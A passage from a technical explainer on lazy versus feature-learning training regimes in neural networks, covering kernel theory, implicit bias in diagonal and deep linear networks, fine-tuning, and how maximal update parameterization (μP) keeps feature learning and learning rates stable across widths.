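At a fixed α, then, a network shifts from learning features to only recombining its random starting features as it grows. If language models did the same, larger ones would form features for shared themes less easily. The influence results suggest the opposite, so random starting features and a frozen kernel probably do not describe how large language models learn during pretraining.

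### Does lazy training generalize worse?

Chizat and colleagues found large losses of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They widened two convolutional networks seven- or eightfold and trained each in the ordinary way and with an output multiplier of ten million:

| Network | Training accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, ordinary | Training accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, lazy |
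|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 99.9% | 89.7% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 99.4% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 56.7% |

This is weaker evidence about inductive bias than it seems, because the lazy networks did not fit their training data. Training was therefore not selecting a worse solution among those that fit. Chizat and colleagues attribute the failure to poor conditioning, meaning that some parts of the function were extremely slow to learn. Two other methods with fixed features scored 82.3% and 84.2% on the test, so much of the gap cannot be due to the lack of feature learning alone.

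Their smaller experiment with artificial data tested width more directly. They trained networks of increasing width to imitate a network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. With the 1/√n multiplier, wider networks became lazy and generalized poorly, but with 1/n the test error stayed close to zero.

On real images, Geiger and colleagues got mixed results. They trained networks on 10,000 images with two classes and, in the main experiments, stopped only when the network had fitted every image by a set margin:

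| Network | Data | Regime with lower test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Digits, letters, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Digits compressed to 10 numbers each | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 photographs | Feature learning |
| Convolutional | Clothing | Unclear |

Feature learning therefore does not guarantee better generalization. However, these tasks provide little evidence about abstract features, because Geiger and colleagues formed each class by grouping the original categories at random, so the categories in a class may have shared no concept for a network to find.

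They also found that wider networks did better in both regimes when α√n was held fixed. But averaging the outputs of 20 networks of moderate width gave a similar improvement, so the extra width mainly reduced random differences between runs.

The advantage of feature learning can grow with the amount of data. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, a convolutional network's test error fell roughly as P^(−β), where P is the number of training examples and β was about 1/3 for lazy training and 1/2 for feature learning. Halving the error would therefore take about eight times as much data with lazy training and about four times as much with feature learning.

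Geiger, Petrini and Wyart offer a simple model of how such a difference could arise. The input has d numbers, but the label depends on only one of them. For a network with one hidden layer, their scaling arguments give

β(lazy) = d/(3d − 2) and β(feature) = (d + (d − 1)/2)/(3d − 2).

With d = 100, these are 0.34 and 0.50. The match with the handwritten digits is striking but may be partly luck, because no single number determines which digit an image shows.

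In this model, feature learning makes the first-layer weights grow along the informative direction, so the network becomes less sensitive to the other 99 numbers. When the researchers shrank those numbers by hand before training a lazy network, it did about as well as the feature-learning one. They also report that, on real data, kernel regression with the NTK taken from the end of feature learning performs about as well as the trained network. In these cases, much of the benefit of feature learning comes from replacing the initial kernel with one that suits the task.

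### Fine-tuning starts with a better kernel

That result suggests that a kernel account may still apply to fine-tuning large models. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so its initial kernel already reflects the features learned in pretraining. If the weights then move only slightly, the same equations apply, with the pretrained weights as θ₀.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often followed the kernel's predictions when they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, which resembles what the model did in pretraining. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning is not always lazy, but that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights can keep it lazy. It also gives an upper limit on how far the fine-tuned model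 can differ from its linear approximation.

A model that fine-tunes lazily can use both the abstract and the surface features it acquired in pretraining. This could help explain why Tülu 3 learned spurious correlations at all three sizes. A pretrained model already distinguishes Malay from English, so fine-tuning would only have to connect that distinction to short answers. This explanation applies only to the extent that Tülu 3's fine-tuning was close to linear. If it was, any tendency of the larger versions to favour meaning over wording would have to come from their pretrained features.

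More feature learning during fine-tuning would not necessarily help. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compared ordinary training with training of the linearized network and found that ordinary training gives more weight to easy examples, including those that an easy-to-learn spurious feature classifies correctly. Feature learning helped networks learn the relation between two symbols when no surface cue gave the answer, but on the coloured digits, where colour does, it could make a network rely on colour even sooner.

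## How does feature learning change which solution is selected?

In a lazy network, the initial kernel determines which functions are easy to learn. When hidden features can change, the data also help determine this. Theorists have exactly solved a few simple networks in this regime. Training in those networks tends toward solutions that use few inputs, because it learns the strongest pattern first and may fit the data before learning the others.

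### One equation with two answers

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a diagonal linear network, in which every input has its own hidden units and no layer mixes the inputs. It computes

f(x) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where bᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

This model is ordinary linear regression as a function of its inputs, but gradient descent adjusts u and v rather than b, which changes the solution it reaches. Every u and v starts at α, so every b starts at zero.

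Suppose the only training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a correct output of 1. Any weights with 2b₁ + b₂ = 1 fit it. The gradient for each uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so uᵢ grows exponentially while vᵢ shrinks, and with small steps the weights follow

b₁ = 2α² sinh(2s) and b₂ = 2α² sinh(s).

Here s rises from zero during training, and sinh(s) is (eˢ − e⁻ˢ)/2. Training ends when 2b₁ + b₂ reaches 1.

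If α is large, s stays small, sinh(s) is almost equal to s, and b₁ is twice as large as b₂. That gives (0.4, 0.2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If α is tiny, s has to become large. Then b₁ grows like e²ˢ and b₂ only like eˢ, so b₁ fits the example by itself while b₂ is still close to zero, giving (0.5, 0).

| Starting value α | b₁ | b₂ | Share of the output from x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
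| Very large (lazy) | 0.400 | 0.200 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 | 99% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 100% |

Woodworth and colleagues proved the general version. Whenever training fits the data exactly, it ends at the solution that minimizes

Q(b) = α² Σᵢ q(bᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

This penalty is close to a sum of squares when α is large, and close to a multiple of the sum of absolute values when α is very small. The sum of absolute values usually favours sparse solutions, which set most weights to zero, but it also depends on the sizes of the remaining weights. For example, the weights (0, 1) also use only one input, but training doesn't end there because their absolute values add up to 1 rather than 0.5.

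No kernel produces this preference for a small sum of absolute values, and the preference can determine whether a network generalizes. If only r of d inputs matter, the sparse solution needs a number of examples roughly proportional to r log d to generalize, while the solution with the smallest sum of squares needs a number proportional to d. With fewer examples than that, a lazy network can fit all its training data and still predict poorly on new data.

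Feature learning also makes the details of the starting weights matter less. If the weights for x₂ start three times as large as those for x₁, the lazy solution moves from (0.4, 0.2) to about (0.15, 0.69), so the network relies mainly on x₂. As the starting weights shrink toward zero, the solution still approaches (0.5, 0). But that limit is hard to reach in practice, because a two-layer network of this kind may need exponentially small starting weights. In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard starting weights put training near the edge of the lazy regime.

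### The strongest patterns come first

A deep linear network does mix its inputs, since it has ordinary layers of weights, but it leaves out the max(0, ·) step. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns when its inputs are uncorrelated and equally large. They split the data into patterns, each of which links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. A pattern's strength s measures how closely the two vary together. In a network with two layers of weights and a small start, the amount u of a pattern that the network has learned follows

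du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ,

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Growth depends on u, so learning is very slow at first, then speeds up, and levels off when u reaches s. The time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at u = 0.000001, the network has learned half of the stronger one at time 1.9τ, when it has learned less than 0.01% of the weaker one. It doesn't learn half of the weaker one until 6.9τ. A network with a single layer of weights would learn half of each by 0.69τ, so the order comes from multiplying layers together and not from the data alone. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen this one-at-a-time learning, including smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier gradient steps.

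Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items from a family tree with five levels of branching, where each item had 1,000 properties. Linear networks with small random starting weights came close to the predicted curves, and so did a nonlinear network on this task. The strongest patterns in such data are the broad divisions of the tree, because many items share them, so the network learns a distinction like "animal or plant" before it learns to tell one bird from another.

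The order in which a network learns patterns affects the final solution only in some cases. With uncorrelated inputs and enough hidden units, this network eventually learns every pattern, so the order matters only if training stops early. But the order has a lasting effect when the strong patterns already fit the data, as b₁ did above, because no error remains to drive learning of the others. It also matters when the network has too few hidden units to learn every pattern. A linear network with ten hidden units ends up with the ten strongest patterns. Widening it to twenty lets it represent the next ten too, but doesn't change which patterns it prefers.

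### A shortcut or a relation

Feature learning favours strong signals. The broad categories in the family-tree dataset happened to be strong, so that result isn't evidence that feature learning favours abstraction. On the coloured digits, x₁ could stand for colour and x₂ for shape, with colour the larger signal. The lazy solution then takes 80% of its output from colour, and feature learning raises that to nearly 100%. If shape were the larger signal, the same mechanism would discard colour.

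Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a result of this kind for nonlinear networks. In their data, a simple threshold on one input separates the two classes. Other inputs may identify the class just as reliably, but only nonlinearly, for example by being 1 or −1 for one class and 0 for the other. If training converges, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained in the feature-learning regime, ends up using only the threshold input, however many of the others there are. They also proved a similar result for lazy training on a narrower kind of data, so feature learning isn't the only cause.

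To look for the same behaviour in real images, they trained small networks on 2,048 features from a pretrained image classifier and found the few directions in those features that each network relied on. They then built mixed inputs, with those directions from one image and everything else from another. With three directions from the first image, a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds gave that image's correct label to 91.5% of the mixed inputs, compared with 91.9% accuracy on ordinary ones. A lazy network needed six directions for a similar result. A new network trained without the first network's three directions still did well, so the first network had ignored a lot of useful information.

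By contrast, feature learning helps in the same-or-different task of Tong and Pehlevan. This task has no linear shortcut, because no threshold on a weighted sum of the inputs solves it. Their approximate theory predicts that a network in the feature-learning regime will reach about 97% accuracy on new symbols after training on only five. Feature learning also helped in two image tasks. In one, the network compared two blocks of random black and white squares. In the other, it compared shapes made of five squares, where a rotated copy counted as the same. Networks with more feature learning needed fewer training examples in these tasks, and larger images hurt their performance less.

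These results suggest, but don't prove, that feature learning would make a network drop a relation between inputs if something easier predicted the target equally well. Morwani and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent once the class is known, which excludes such relations, and neither study gave a network both a linear shortcut and a relation to learn from.

### Too much feature learning

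Tong and Pehlevan also gave the networks a harder task, which was to judge whether two photographs belonged to the same category when the test categories had not appeared in training. More feature learning generally helped there too, but the network with the most feature learning did worst. They suspect that it overfitted to individual photographs.

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found a similar optimum in ordinary image classification. They trained four standard convolutional networks with different output multipliers, adjusting the learning rate to match. A smaller multiplier means more feature learning. They compared only networks that had reached at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, one network's best test accuracy was 53.57% with the usual multiplier of 1 and 59.76% with a multiplier of 1/16. Reducing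 the multiplier further lowered test accuracy, and all four networks had an optimum of this kind.

Yeom and colleagues explain this using a two-layer network that separates two noisy clusters of points. When the starting weights are small, the hidden units first turn toward the average of the training examples in their class, and only later grow enough to reduce the loss. Smaller starting weights make the turning phase longer and the alignment tighter. But the average of a limited sample points slightly away from the true centre of the class, so a network that aligns with it too closely fits the sampling error, which they call over-alignment. Larger starting weights let the units fit more of the noise in individual examples, which is ordinary overfitting. The best starting scale balances the two errors.

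As the training set grows, the sample average moves closer to the true centre, so the ideal amount of feature learning in this model rises. The proof assumes that training examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and those of different classes in opposing ones, which is probably not true of photographs. The experiments are therefore better evidence that an optimum exists than that over-alignment causes it. They also measure accuracy on new images of the same kind, so they don't show whether the best network used more abstract features.

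### What fine-tuning inherits from pretraining

Richness depends on the balance between layers as well as the overall scale of the weights or output. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) derives exact solutions for two-layer linear networks that start with a fixed imbalance between their layers, which training by small steps preserves. If the first layer starts much larger than the second, the network can fit the data by changing the second layer and leave its features almost unchanged. Such a network can be lazy even when its weights are small overall.

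This balance matters for fine-tuning. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) trained diagonal linear networks in two stages. After pretraining, they kept the hidden weights, reset the output weights to a chosen size, and made the network's output start again from zero. They then derived the penalty that fine-tuning implicitly minimizes and found four regimes.

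Suppose pretraining gave x₁ a weight of 0.1 and x₂ a weight of 1, and that fine-tuning again has to satisfy 2b₁ + b₂ = 1:

| Fine-tuning regime | What training implicitly minimizes | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Sum of squares | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Feature learning, independent of pretraining | Sum of absolute values | (0.5, 0) |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Sum of squares, each divided by the size of the pretrained weight | (0.14, 0.71) |
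| Feature learning, dependent on pretraining | A compromise between sparsity and reuse | Varies with the starting scales |

Pretraining can thus reverse which input the network relies on, even when the fine-tuning data are identical. The kernel account of fine-tuning in the previous section corresponds to the lazy regime that depends on pretraining. Anguita and colleagues also proved that the more strongly this network's penalty depends on the pretrained weights, the weaker its preference for sparse solutions has to be.

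With a smaller first layer before pretraining, fine-tuning favors sparsity more and reuse of pretrained features less. This helps when the new task needs only a few of those features and hurts when it needs all of them, at least if the network learned the pretraining task perfectly. Very large starting weights remove the benefits of both reuse and sparsity, because fine-tuning then proceeds as if the network had learned nothing in pretraining.

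To test the theory on a realistic network, the researchers pretrained an image classifier on 98 of CIFAR-100's categories and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty randomly chosen pairs. Smaller starting weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and larger starting weights throughout the network reduced it. The trend across individual settings was uneven, and the researchers didn't control how many features the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks shared.

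Two models of different sizes could therefore learn different rules from the same fine-tuning data because they were pretrained differently or because the initial balance between their layers was different.

### A change of width can be a change of richness

As the previous section explained, widening a network at a fixed output scale makes training lazier. Woodworth and colleagues worked out how this affects which solution training selects, using a version of the diagonal network in which each input has k hidden units with random starting weights. If the starting output has size σ, the solution depends on σ√k.

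Suppose σ stays at 0.002 and the network is trained on 2b₁ + b₂ = 1 again. Their formula, which is exact only for infinite width, gives (b₁, b₂) of about (0.47, 0.07) at width 100, (0.42, 0.16) at width 10,000 and (0.40, 0.20) at width 1,000,000. The share of the output that comes from x₂ rises from 7% to 20% only because the wider networks are lazier. If x₂ were the abstract feature, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that wider networks rely more on abstraction.

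A dispute about forgetting seems to have arisen in this way. Networks that learn several tasks in turn tend to forget the earlier ones. Some researchers had found that wider networks forget less, while others found that this benefit vanished with longer training. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, widened networks under two scaling rules. Forgetting fell with width under the rule that makes wide networks lazy, but not under the one that maintains feature learning. They also found that longer training changes the kernel more, which would explain why the benefit of width had vanished.

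Comparing which rules networks learn at different widths can go wrong for the same reason as comparing how much they forget, although forgetting is not a choice between two rules. Depth may cause a similar problem, since the usual scaling rules also let features change more as layers are added. In preliminary tests with a scaling rule that corrects for this, Graldi and colleagues found no clear effect of depth on forgetting.

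When networks learned the tasks in sequence, the amount of feature learning that gave the best final accuracy across all tasks was about the same at every width tested, roughly a tenth of the standard feature-learning setting. Above that amount, wider networks did no better. When the same networks learned all the image categories together, extra width and more feature learning both helped.

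## How does maximal update parameterization keep training alike across widths?

Maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a rule for how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should change with width so that training doesn't become lazier as the network grows wider. Yang and Hu (2020) derived it in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* from a few requirements on how training should behave.

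### From three requirements to a table of settings

Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, list the requirements. As the width n grows:

- the sum that each hidden unit computes at initialization stays about the same size
- each training step changes the network's outputs by about the same amount
- each training step changes the hidden features by about the same amount

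As in the analysis of lazy training, the sum of n numbers of size 1 has size about √n if their signs are random, as with starting weights, and about n if they mostly share a sign, as with the changes training makes.

To see why the changes share a sign, suppose a layer receives the numbers x_j, and moving unit i's sum in the direction g_i would lower the loss. Gradient descent then changes each weight by ΔW_ij = η g_i x_j, where η is the learning rate. For a similar input x′, these weight changes shift unit i's sum by η g_i Σⱼ x_j x′_j. Most of the products x_j x′_j are positive because x and x′ are alike.

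In a network with d inputs, several hidden layers of n units, and a few outputs, the weights between two hidden layers should start at a size of about 1/√n, so that the n terms each unit sums, which have random signs, add up to about 1. Training should change each of these weights by only about 1/n, because the n terms that come from the changes share a sign and so also add up to about 1.

Changes to the output weights should also be about 1/n, and so should their starting values. Training moves the hidden features in whichever direction the output weights make useful, so the features' changes line up with those weights. If the output weights started at about 1/√n, a constant change in the features would change the output by about √n. The input weights don't need to scale with width, because each unit in the first layer adds up only d terms.

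The learning rates follow from these sizes. Adam, an optimizer used to train many language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient on small batches of examples, moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient. Hidden units affect the output through weights of size 1/n, so gradients are about 1/n for the input and hidden weights and about 1 for the output weights.

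*Tensor Programs V* (2022), which extended μP from SGD to Adam, sets out the result beside the standard parameterization, the default in common software:

| Setting | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance, standard | 1/d | 1/n | 1/n |
| Starting variance, μP | 1/d | 1/n | 1/n² |
| SGD learning rate, standard | η | η | η |
| SGD learning rate, μP | ηn | η | η/n |
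| Adam learning rate, standard | η | η | η |
| Adam learning rate, μP | η | η/n | η/n |

Under the three requirements alone, some weights could stay frozen, because a layer's features also change when the layer below it changes. "Maximal" refers to the further requirement that every layer's own weights contribute as much as they can without making training unstable. Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable parameterization in their family that meets this requirement, apart from equivalent ways of writing the same rule.

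### The exponents

In Yang and Hu's formulation, each layer has a fixed multiplier n^(−a), where n is the network's width. The layer's weights are W = n^(−a) w, and training adjusts w. The entries of w start with variance n^(−2b), and the SGD learning rate is ηn^(−c) for all layers.

The weights W therefore start at a size of n^(−(a+b)). The multiplier affects learning twice, because it scales both the gradient that w receives and the effect of any change in w. So W learns at an effective rate of ηn^(−(2a+c)). Matching these two expressions to the table gives:

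| Exponent | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2a + c | −1 | 0 | 1 |

These six equations have seven unknowns, so one can be chosen freely. Yang and Hu choose c = 0, which makes a equal to −1/2, 0 and 1/2 for the three kinds of weights, and b equal to 1/2 for all of them.

Choosing c = −1 instead gives b = 0 throughout and an output multiplier of 1/n, but the network trains identically. For a network with one hidden layer, this is the multiplier with which Chizat and colleagues' wide networks kept generalizing well.

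### A worked example

Suppose a developer has tuned a transformer of width 256 and found that an Adam learning rate of 0.01 works best. The developer now wants to train a version of width 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. Under μP, the learning rate for the hidden matrices becomes

0.01 × 256/4,096 = 0.000625.

The output weights get the same reduction. The word embeddings, which are a language model's input weights, keep a learning rate of 0.01.

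In one step at width 256, each of a hidden unit's 256 incoming weights moves by about 0.01. If the unit's inputs have size 1 and all the weight changes push its sum in the same direction, the sum moves by 256 × 0.01 = 2.56. At width 4,096, the learning rate is 16 times smaller, so each weight moves by 0.000625 and the sum still moves by 4,096 × 0.000625 = 2.56. With the learning rate used at width 256, it would have moved by 40.96.

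The starting weights also change with width. If the hidden and output weights both have a standard deviation of 0.0625 at width 256, the standard deviation of the hidden weights falls to 0.0156 at width 4,096 under either parameterization. That of the output weights falls to 0.0039 under μP and 0.0156 under the standard parameterization. The two parameterizations can be identical at width 256 because μP specifies only how settings should change with width.

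Transformers also need a change to how they scale attention scores, which determine how much one token draws on another. Each score is the dot product of two vectors. Designers usually divide it by the square root of the vectors' dimension, which suits uncorrelated vectors. Training makes the vectors correlated, so μP divides by the dimension itself.

### Why a single learning rate is not enough

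Yang and Hu show that lowering the learning rate as the network widens can't keep training alike across widths under the standard parameterization. They follow one SGD step in a linear network with two hidden layers, training only the matrix between them. At width n, a learning rate of n^(−c) changes the output by about n^(1−c). Keeping that change constant requires c = 1, but then each hidden feature changes by only about 1/√n, so the network becomes lazy as it widens.

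With Adam, different parts of a standard transformer need different learning rates. *Tensor Programs V* reports that over the first four steps of training, the outputs and attention scores changed more in wider models, while the word embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. In a very wide model, a learning rate low enough to keep the outputs from changing too much would leave the embeddings almost untrained. This probably explains why a standard transformer of width 8,192 had a higher training loss than its μP counterpart, even when each was trained at its best learning rate.

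### Either a kernel or feature learning

The exponents a, b and c describe a large family of parameterizations. Yang and Hu considered those that are stable, meaning that activations and outputs don't grow without limit as the network widens, and non-trivial, meaning that training changes the outputs at all. They proved that in the infinite-width limit, each of these parameterizations either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

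An exponent r determines which. Hidden features change by about n^(−r) during training, so r = 0 means feature learning and any positive r leads to a kernel. If the output weights have size n^(−s) and a hidden layer's effective SGD learning rate is n^(−q), its own updates give

r = s + q − 1.

Under μP, s is 1 and q is 0, so r is 0. In the usual neural tangent kernel setup, s is 1/2 and q is 1, so r is 1/2. The standard parameterization with an SGD learning rate of 1/n gives the same values, so it is also lazy in the limit.

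The linear approximation behind the neural tangent kernel becomes exact as width goes to infinity if r is positive. When r is 0, training changes each unit's summed input enough that the curvature of the activation function matters at any width.

Karkada reaches a similar conclusion for a three-layer linear network by counting the free choices in its multipliers and starting scales. Requiring stable training and a contribution from every layer leaves only one free choice, which sets how much the hidden features change. The kernel regime is at one end of that range and μP is at the other.

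The proof covers fully connected networks trained by SGD for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width, with either tanh or a smooth version of max(0, ·) as the activation function. Outside those conditions there are exceptions. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer learns features and follows a kernel at the same time if only its first layer is trained. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to Adam and other adaptive optimizers.

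A network in the kernel limit can't benefit from pretraining, because training leaves its features as they were at random initialization. Yang and Hu tested this with Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random. In feature-learning networks, the vectors for cities separated more clearly from those for states as width increased, and the infinitely wide one did best at analogies such as "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?"

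Greater width therefore does not have to weaken features that reflect meaning. Lazy theory conflicted with the influence results for large language models because it assumed the 1/√n output scale, and using a different scale removes the conflict.

The same correction can affect which solution training selects, as in the diagonal networks of Woodworth and colleagues. Their solution depends on σ√k, where σ is the starting output and k is the width, so widening the networks with σ fixed changed the solution. Under μP, the starting output shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, because k output weights of size 1/k with random signs add up to about 1/√k. If σ shrinks that way, σ√k stays constant, and by their formula so does the solution.

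### The condition on spectral norms

There is a more compact way to state μP, which *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) introduced and Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026), in *Extending μP*, use to derive rules for new optimizers. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the condition is that

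‖W‖ and ‖ΔW‖ both stay proportional to √(n_out/n_in),

where ΔW is the change in one training step. A list of n numbers of size 1 is a vector of length √n. A layer therefore has to turn a vector of length √n_in into one of length √n_out, and its update has to do the same if the features are to change by a constant amount.

Both norms should be constant for a square hidden matrix. At width 10,000, a typical hidden weight starts at about 0.01 and moves by about 0.0001. This is only 1% of its starting size, but the weights change in a coordinated way, so the features still change substantially. Small changes in individual weights are therefore not enough to make a network lazy. In the usual kernel setup, the same weight would move by about 0.000001.

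Gupta and colleagues assume that updates don't cancel the existing weights, that the nonlinear step roughly preserves the size of its input, and that the batch size stays fixed as the network widens. They note that a fixed batch size is often a poor choice, since larger models usually benefit from larger batches.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Developers use μP mainly to save money. Finding a good learning rate takes many training runs, which are too expensive for the largest models. If the best learning rate doesn't change with width, a developer can find it on a small model and use it on a large one, applying the scalings in the table.

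*Tensor Programs V* reports that in plain networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the standard parameterization, but stayed stable under μP. It also reports that in translation models and the language model BERT, copying settings from a small model to a large one made training diverge under the standard parameterization but worked under μP.

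The largest test used the design of GPT-3. The researchers tuned a model of width 256 with about 40 million weights, then trained a model of width 4,096 with 6.7 billion weights. The search took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings, and its benchmark results were comparable to those of a 13-billion-weight GPT-3. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and also ran at lower numerical precision, so the difference in loss may not be due to the settings alone.

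Another experiment kept the settings fixed while widening a four-layer GPT-3 model from 256 to 32,768 units. Apart from a brief period that may have been noise, the wider models matched or beat the narrower ones throughout training. The wider models therefore needed less data to reach a given loss, but we can't tell from a lower loss whether they were using more abstract features.

Not every setting transfers. The best amount of dropout or weight decay, which both limit overfitting, depends on dataset size as well as model size. *Tensor Programs V* warns that copying settings may also not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets.

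### Why the infinite-width limit doesn't explain transfer

Under μP, training approaches a definite limit as width grows, so the loss eventually settles and the best learning rate should too. Transfer is useful only because the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss. If both settled at the same width, any small model wide enough to reveal the best learning rate would already perform as well as the large model, and there would be no reason to train the large one. *Tensor Programs V* raises the question of why the learning rate settles first but leaves it open.

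*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) makes this precise. Suppose the gap between a model's loss and its infinite-width value shrinks as n^(−α), and the error in its best learning rate shrinks as n^(−β). A loss curve is nearly flat at its lowest point, so a small error in the learning rate costs only about the square of that error, or n^(−2β). Transfer is "fast" when this cost shrinks sooner than the loss gap, which requires

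β > α/2.

If α and β are both 1, for example, making the small model ten times as wide cuts the loss gap by a factor of ten and the extra loss from a slightly wrong learning rate by a factor of a hundred. The same condition determines whether tuning on a small model saves computation. This condition is not guaranteed to hold, and the paper gives simple examples with and without fast transfer.

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate under μP approaches a nonzero constant as width grows. The result applies to deep linear networks after any given number of training steps. In the same networks under the standard parameterization, the best learning rate approaches zero. The theorem does not cover nonlinear networks, which provide most of the evidence for transfer.

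*Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) offers an explanation based on the shape of the loss. Sharpness is the loss's curvature in its most steeply curved direction, and it limits how large the learning rate can be. For a simple quadratic loss with curvature λ, gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more at each step if the learning rate η is greater than 2/λ. In the paper's experiments, sharpness followed nearly the same path at every width under μP but fell with width under the neural tangent parameterization. In some other parameterizations that learn features, learning rates did not transfer, and the sharpness at different widths drifted apart during training.

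If sharpness follows the same path across widths, it makes sense that the same learning rate works. But this doesn't explain why sharpness stops changing with width in modestly wide networks, while the loss keeps changing.

### Standard networks learn features too

People trained standard finite-width networks that learned useful features for years before μP. Yang and Hu say this does not conflict with their result that standard networks become lazy, because that result concerns the infinite-width limit. Innocenti and colleagues say that features do change under the standard parameterization, but that outputs explode with width.

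The result also depends on the optimizer. According to *Tensor Programs V*, a standard network that uses Adam with a learning rate proportional to 1/n still learns some features in the infinite-width limit. Its hidden matrices get the learning rate μP prescribes, but its input weights get one that is too small. So a very wide model would learn in its hidden layers, but its word embeddings would stay close to their starting values.

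In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) trained networks in the standard parameterization with added noise and a penalty on large weights. They found that the gradients used to compute the tangent kernel changed from their initial values. Because their procedure differs from ordinary training, this shows only that the standard parameterization does not force a network to be lazy.

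The objection is therefore right about practical networks, but μP makes comparisons between them fairer. Narrow and wide networks with standard parameterization may both learn features, but by different amounts in different layers. If they learn different rules, the cause could be either their width or this imbalance.

### How much does weight decay contribute?

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, does this by multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is now the strength of the decay. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, less than 1% of a weight's starting value remains after 5,000 steps. By then, the sizes of the weights depend mostly on the balance between decay and new updates, so μP's rule for the starting variance may matter little.

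Scaling the learning rate also changes how quickly weights decay. In the worked example, η falls to 0.000625, so 73% of a hidden weight's starting value would remain after the same 5,000 steps. Keeping the decay per step the same would require raising λ from 0.1 to 1.6.

*Tensor Programs V* recommends AdamW on the grounds that it already scales weight decay correctly. But *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites later research that found learning-rate transfer worked mainly early in training, and that developers had to adjust weight decay to make it last. If so, successful transfer over a long run is weak evidence that μP kept feature learning constant throughout. Measuring how much the hidden features change at each width is a more direct test, but the measurements in *Tensor Programs V* cover only the first few steps.

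### New optimizers and architectures

Gupta and colleagues used the spectral condition to derive μP for six optimizers and found that the best learning rate stayed stable across widths in small language models. Muon, a recent optimizer for hidden matrices, needs no change in learning rate as width grows, because it gives every update a spectral norm proportional to √(n_out/n_in). Adam needs the 1/n reduction because it controls the size of each entry separately, and their combined effect grows with width.

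For linear networks, the rules also carry over to predictive coding, a proposed account of learning in the brain in which units adjust their activity to reduce prediction errors before any weights change. Innocenti and colleagues proved that the parameterizations that give these networks stable feature learning are the same under predictive coding as under ordinary gradient descent.

Changes in architecture can be more disruptive. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (Liu and Gu, 2026) derives μP for a type of language model that replaces standard attention with a running memory. Gates control how much of the memory the model keeps and how strongly it writes new information. The gates' weight matrices need learning rates proportional to 1/√n instead of the usual μP scaling. With this parameterization, the best learning rate transferred across widths under both AdamW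 and SGD, but it did not under the standard parameterization.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks in which signals take several routes. It fixes the average update size across the whole network, so individual layers can change by different amounts.

Liu and Gu also describe earlier work on Mamba, another model with a running memory. In that work, neither the original μP rules nor the spectral condition produced feature learning until researchers derived a correction. An experimenter who widens such a model using the transformer rules could unintentionally change its richness too.

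## Do networks of different widths learn the same features?

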